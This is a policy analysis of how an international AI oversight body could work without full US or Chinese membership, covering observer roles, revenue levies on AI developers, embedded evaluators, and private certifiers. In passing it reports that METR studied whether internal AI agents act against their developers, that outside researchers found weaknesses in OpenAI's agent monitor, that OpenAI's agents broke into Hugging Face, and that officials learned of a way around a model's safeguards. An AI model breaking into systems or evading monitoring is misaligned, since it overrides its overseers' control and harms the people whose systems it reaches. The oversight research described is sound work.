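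A small AI body could also end up binding only the countries that are furthest behind in AI. If members limited their own developers while American and Chinese ones carried on, they would put themselves at a disadvantage and hardly reduce the danger. The body can avoid this by applying its early rules to any model sold in the member states, whoever built it. Limits on training should not take effect until at least one of the two leading AI states accepts them, and a member that doubts the second would follow should be free to wait until both have accepted.

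Rival blocs are harder to avoid. If China's organisation and the states behind the September call for controls on frontier AI each wrote their own testing standards, developers would have to pay for testing twice, and governments might trust only their own bloc's results. The two groups could agree on a common form for incident reports with little effort, and states that belong to both could pass information between them. Neither step would stop governments from choosing a side if relations between the United States and China got worse.

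Members might also lose access to the best models. Abecassis and colleagues warn that a foreign provider can limit or cut off its service at any time, and that security agencies will probably press developers not to publish the weights of the most dangerous models. For now, members could fall back on openly available models, which the blueprint puts three months behind closed ones in one passage and more than six months behind in another. Most companies and hospitals could tolerate either gap, but a cyber-defence agency facing attackers with the newest systems would find it much harder.

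This risk is a good reason for the body to begin with rules that American developers would accept. If it began by demanding access to their unreleased models, it might lose both the models and the developers' cooperation before its testers had proved useful.

### Places for states that won't join fully

The test-ban treaty has created a partial form of membership by accident. A country that has signed but not ratified it can host stations, receive data, pay dues and vote in the preparatory organisation. The United States has done this for three decades, under presidents who supported the treaty and presidents who disliked it, and none of them needed another Senate vote to continue. CERN also lets non-members take part. The United States has never been a member, but it promised $531 million towards the Large Hadron Collider in 1997, many of its scientists work there, and its government sits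 in the council as a non-voting observer.

An AI body could offer a leading AI state a similar role. The state's technical staff could attend meetings on testing methods, exchange incident reports and keep a contact on duty for emergencies. The state could pay for the parts it used, as the United States does at the CTBTO. The body would keep the state's records and working contacts, so a friendlier government could resume cooperation within weeks.

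The drawback is that states may settle for partial membership. The United States gets the monitoring data whether or not it ratifies the nuclear test ban treaty, so access to the data is no reason to ratify. An AI body should therefore make an observer's access depend on what the observer shares. A state that reports its own incidents could see the other members' reports. If it stopped reporting, it would receive only urgent warnings. Observers should also have no vote on inspections they don't accept themselves.

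Inspections need some preparation even if no leading state will allow them yet. The CTBTO employs 33 people, a tenth of its staff, in a division for inspections that it has no power to carry out. In 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, practised an inspection in Namibia, with some playing the inspectors and others the country under suspicion. An AI body could rehearse inspections in its members' data centres. Its inspectors would learn which records they needed and how to protect a company's secrets. They could also show a hesitant US or Chinese government what a visit would involve.

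## What roles could private firms play?

An AI body that can't count on the US or Chinese government might turn to AI companies. They train the models and run many of the data centres, and the largest can easily afford sums that would strain a science ministry's budget. A company could help fund the body, give it computing power and access to models, join as a member with some say in its decisions, or work for it under contract.

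### How oil companies pay for spills

In 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall and spilled its cargo. Governments later set up an international fund to compensate victims when a spill costs more than the shipowner has to pay. The current version, the 1992 International Oil Pollution Compensation Fund, has about 120 member states, but its money comes almost entirely from companies. Any company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil a year by sea in a member state must contribute.

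Each government tells the Fund's secretariat which companies received oil and how much. The member states decide how much money the Fund needs, and the secretariat bills each company in proportion to the oil it received. If the Fund needed £15 million and companies had received 1.5 billion tonnes, the rate would be one penny a tonne, and a refiner that had received 20 million tonnes would owe £200,000.

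Companies pay for the Fund, so no parliament has to approve the money each year and a government can't stop it by leaving it out of the budget. But the Fund relies on its member states to make the companies pay. The treaty requires each state to make payment a duty under its own law, but a state doesn't have to cover a company's unpaid bill unless it has agreed to. Companies have paid nearly all of what the Fund has billed them.

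Governments have been less reliable. Some fail to report which companies received oil, so the secretariat doesn't know whom to bill. Since 2008 the Fund has held back compensation from the public authorities of states that are at least two reports behind, but that penalty matters only to a state that has had a spill.

The Fund operates without the full participation of either leading AI state. The United States never joined and has its own national fund, while China takes part only on behalf of Hong Kong. Their absence does little harm because the charge applies to oil delivered to a member state, whoever produced or shipped it.

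### What AI developers might pay

Curl suggests that an AI body could charge for audits. He counts about 45 companies with the resources to build their own general-purpose models. A fee of $200,000 from each would raise $9 million a year, which he rounds up to $10 million. The companies could afford it, since listed American companies spend an average of $2.2 million complying with a single financial reporting law. But $9 million is 9 per cent of the invented inspectorate's budget, and a $200,000 fee would not cover one of its $500,000 visits. If the body audited only the ten largest developers, it would collect $2 million.

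A levy on revenue could raise much more. The table applies an illustrative rate of 0.1 per cent. Annualised revenue usually means a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, so for a fast-growing company it is higher than its revenue over the past year.

| Revenue | Amount | Status | Levy at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, annualised, 2025 | Over $20 billion | Confirmed by its finance chief | $20 million |
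| OpenAI, annualised, September 2026 | Near $70 billion | Reported, unnamed sources | $70 million |
| Anthropic, annualised, July 2026 | Over $65 billion | Reported, unnamed source | $65 million |
| Alphabet, all business, 2025 | Over $400 billion | Confirmed in its annual results | $400 million |

The confirmed OpenAI figure comes from Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). The reported figures come from Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) and Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). If the reported figures are right, OpenAI and Anthropic together would owe $135 million a year, more than the inspectorate's budget.

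A treaty that imposed a levy on revenue would have to define revenue carefully. Alphabet, which owns Google, earns most of its revenue from advertising. A levy on all its revenue would raise $400 million, but a levy on AI revenue alone would let the company dispute how much of its search advertising income counts as AI revenue.

Like the oil charge, a levy could survive a government's decision to cut funding. Once a country passes a law requiring its developers to pay the body, they must keep paying until the legislature repeals it. Developers should pay the body directly. If the US Treasury collected the money first, Congress would normally have to approve passing it on, and a government could withhold it as easily as dues.

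However, a company owes the levy only because national law requires it. If the United States repealed its law or stopped enforcing it, the body could not collect the money in San Francisco. The remaining members could copy the oil fund and charge companies on their sales in member states. If 40 per cent of the two companies' reported revenue came from those countries, the levy would raise $54 million without American consent.

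The US government would probably object to a levy of 0.1 per cent. In June 2025 Canada dropped a 3 per cent tax on large digital companies the day before the first payments were due, because Donald Trump had broken off trade talks over it. The levy would be much lower, but a government that rejects international control of AI might object more to its purpose than to its cost.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

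Many companies could contribute money, but access to a closed model has to come from its developer. Belfield argues that governments can focus on the five to ten largest companies, and that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, whereas each good under nuclear export controls has between six and 59 manufacturers. This concentration makes oversight practical, but no other company can replace a developer that refuses access.

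Some AI developers have already voluntarily let outsiders study their models. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR studied whether AI agents working inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes.

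On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. Nine days later, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended that embedded assessments run continuously and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least once a quarter.

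By mid-October six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems at Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought much more control over what outsiders could publish.

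OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four evaluators on 16 November. METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. The table compares the other three arrangements with two of Anthropic's.

| Evaluator | Company | Work | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Employee-level access for six people | Its findings, with narrow redactions |
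| SecureBio | Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months | Two reports, with confidential details removed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

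Apollo insisted on being free to explain the limits of its work, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this freedom an essential part of the agreement. One considerable limit is that Apollo can't publish what an employee says in conversation unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Thezvi welcomes the pilots but thinks they fall well short of Altman's promise.

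None of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. They may, but in November OpenAI had not given the evaluators employee-level access.

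Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*.

Even so, evaluators with access have published findings critical of the companies. In May METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its own conclusion. In October a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another non-profit, reported several new weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents.

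A larger METR study in November estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR had about 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviewed staff. But redactions limited the detail it could give about the acceleration, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. An Anthropic co-founder said this work had begun before Amodei's pledge and was separate from it, so it doesn't show what the pledge achieved.

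An international body could negotiate similar agreements, and 40 governments that control access to their markets should get better terms than a small non-profit. The body would need enough staff to use the access these agreements gave it. When METR and Redwood investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, they had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. They admitted that the agents doing this analysis had worse judgment than human researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

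The body would also need computing power. METR takes no fees from developers but accepts free use of their models. Free use would save an international body money, but it would let the company under examination decide how many tests the body could run. The body would do better to pay the normal price for testing and to run openly available models on computers that no frontier developer controls.

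### Members that can't vote

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for radio frequencies and telecommunications standards, has about 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations as members alongside 194 states. A company pays at least 31,800 Swiss francs a year to join the ITU's standards or radio sector as a full member, or 10,600 francs to take part in a single study group. Companies and other non-state members provide roughly a tenth of the ITU's budget.

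The companies propose and draft technical standards, can chair the groups that discuss them, and help approve routine ones. Only states vote on the treaty, the budget, the leadership and the allocation of radio frequencies. States also have the final say on standards that affect regulation or policy. A company normally needs its own government's approval to join, so a hostile government can usually keep its companies out.

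A company can have a lot of influence in an international institution without a vote. In 2019 Chinese companies, including the telecommunications firm ZTE and the camera maker Dahua, were helping to draft ITU standards for facial recognition. Many poorer countries adopt such standards as national policy because they lack the experts to write their own. That year Huawei and other Chinese organisations also proposed that the ITU redesign the internet's basic rules. Western governments and many engineers opposed the plan, and the ITU didn't adopt it.

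Frontier developers could have a similar role in an AI body that wrote testing methods, since they know more about their models than anyone else. An inspectorate is different because it would have to judge the companies that belonged to it. Suppose 40 states and ten companies each had one vote, and a finding needed a three-quarters majority. Thirteen votes would be enough to block it, so the companies could do so with the votes of only three states. If companies had no vote, blocking a finding would take 11 states.

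Some international organisations give business a vote. Employers' delegates have a quarter of the votes at the International Labour Organization's annual conference, but workers' delegates have another quarter. An AI body would struggle to balance firms' votes in the same way, because the people who might suffer from an AI accident have no single organisation to represent them.

### Contractors and private certifiers

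An AI body could hire a company to do technical work, as Intelsat did with Comsat. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI, a data company, as its first independent evaluator. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* explains that the two organizations would design tests together. Developers could have Scale test their models and choose whether to share the results with governments. This would save governments the cost of building their own testing facilities.

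Four months later, Meta, a frontier developer, bought 49 per cent of Scale for about $14 billion and hired its chief executive. An independent contractor can therefore become closely tied to a developer mid-contract.

Faculty, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, had commercial ties to the company from the start. Anthropic chose Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and pays for its work. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

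*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a much larger role for private bodies. Governments would license and supervise several competing bodies. A developer could voluntarily join one, which would check that the developer met a heightened standard of care. In return, the law would protect the developer from certain lawsuits when customers misused its models.

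Ball thinks a central government regulator would adapt too slowly to an industry that updates some models almost every week. Private bodies could try different methods and replace those that failed. They could also pass safety information between developers, who might break competition law by sharing it directly.

Private bodies can also work across borders more easily than governments can. An American official has no authority in Tokyo, but a private body can oversee a developer there under a contract with the developer and a licence from the Japanese government. In shipping, private classification societies such as Lloyd's Register in Britain and DNV in Norway have long inspected ships and issued safety certificates on behalf of dozens of governments.

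Shipping also shows a danger of private certification: shipowners usually choose and pay the society that certifies their ships, so a strict society can lose customers. In December 1999 the tanker Erika broke in two off Brittany, weeks after the Italian society RINA had certified it. French courts later convicted RINA and the oil company Total, which had chartered the ship. Ball's design includes safeguards against private bodies lowering their standards to win customers, but these depend on governments supervising the bodies well.

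Legal protection, the reward for joining, would be harder to extend across borders than inspections. An American law can protect a developer in American courts but not in German ones. Forty legislatures would have to act to give a developer the same protection in 40 countries, which is about as much work as ratifying a treaty.

### Are companies steadier than governments?

Companies kept up some technical cooperation while American policy was changing. OpenAI was still working with the British and American testing institutes in September 2025, after both had dropped "safety" from their names, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). METR reviewed a series of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. Developers get expert advice and some credibility from this work, so they have reasons of their own to continue.

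Firms have been less steady about promises that might slow them down. In 2023 Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company removed that pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The pledge had lasted about two and a half years, less than one US presidential term. Anthropic faced the same problem as a government in an AI race, because pausing alone would let its rivals get ahead.

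A company can also break up or change hands. Inflection AI was one of seven companies that made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023. The following March, its chief executive and most of its staff left for Microsoft. Inflection still existed, but it had largely stopped doing the work its commitments covered.

On 29 September 2026 executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Seven weeks later OpenAI cited it when announcing its evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord may therefore have had some effect, but OpenAI can plausibly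 claim to be keeping it without giving anyone the access Altman had promised.

A government may prevent a company from keeping its commitments, even if the company wants to keep them. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for all its customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

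Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. It understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but argued that the flaw was narrow and did not justify a recall. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The department withdrew the restriction on 30 June. Its letter stated that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

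Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. As Anthropic described the order, it made no exception for foreign governments' testers. An international body with a signed access agreement would have had no better claim to an exception, and its inspectors from countries such as Singapore and Brazil would have lost access that evening. The body's founders could ask Washington for a standing export licence for its staff. This would protect them from an order that cut them off unintentionally, but not from a government that meant to shut them out, since it could revoke the licence.

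Companies are more useful for money than for access, because access continues only while the company is willing to admit inspectors and its government allows it. If each condition has an independent 90 per cent chance of holding each year, the chance that access continues for five years is 0.81⁵, or about 35 per cent. If the government could compel the company to admit inspectors, access would depend only on the government, and the chance would be 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent.

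The body could benefit from having two sources of funding. If company payments and a state's dues each had an independent 59 per cent chance of lasting five years, and either would cover the body's essential work, the chance that at least one lasted would be 83 per cent. The true chance is probably lower, because a government that stopped paying might also forbid its companies to pay.

### Paying without taking control

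Developers already help write the rules for testing their own models. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), published in May, recommends ways to design outside tests and is meant to inform emerging standards. Its advice may well be good, since few people have more experience testing frontier models. But a company has an interest in tests it can pass, and an international body that relied on its money, models and experts would find it hard to disagree with the company.

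An AI body could reduce this risk by having every developer pay into one fund under a fixed formula. No company could then pay for its own inspection or restrict its money to a project it liked. The secretariat would decide which companies to inspect and how often. It would also choose the inspectors, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI now choose their own evaluators.

Capping company contributions would limit how much the body could lose if one company left. OpenAI would pay 52 per cent of the $135 million levy on the two companies, more than twice the 22 per cent share that the largest state pays in dues. If each company could provide at most 5 per cent of the $100 million budget, and all companies together at most 20 per cent, one departure would cost the body at most $5 million. But the body would give up most of the levy, and it would need four companies paying the maximum to raise $20 million.

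The founders could exempt a single initial payment from the caps. One year's levy of $135 million would more than cover the $88 million reserve the body would need to get through four years without the largest state's dues. Once the companies had paid, they could not threaten to take the money back.

Companies should not vote on findings about any company, including their competitors. A developer should still see a draft and be able to correct errors or ask the body to remove trade secrets. If they disagree, a panel with no ties to the industry could decide, and the published report should state how any redactions affected its conclusions. Contracts with private evaluators should bar them from other business with developers and end automatically if a developer buys a stake in the evaluator.

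Even with these rules, not everyone affected by company influence would see it as legitimate. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of overseeing AI and rates the voluntary commitments of frontier developers as the weakest design. One of its tests is whether the people affected by a decision can challenge, review and override it. The ratings are one analyst's judgment, but this test is sensible for an AI body. A farmer in Kenya has no vote in California and no shares in Anthropic, but if states ran the body, her government could at least ask for an inspection.
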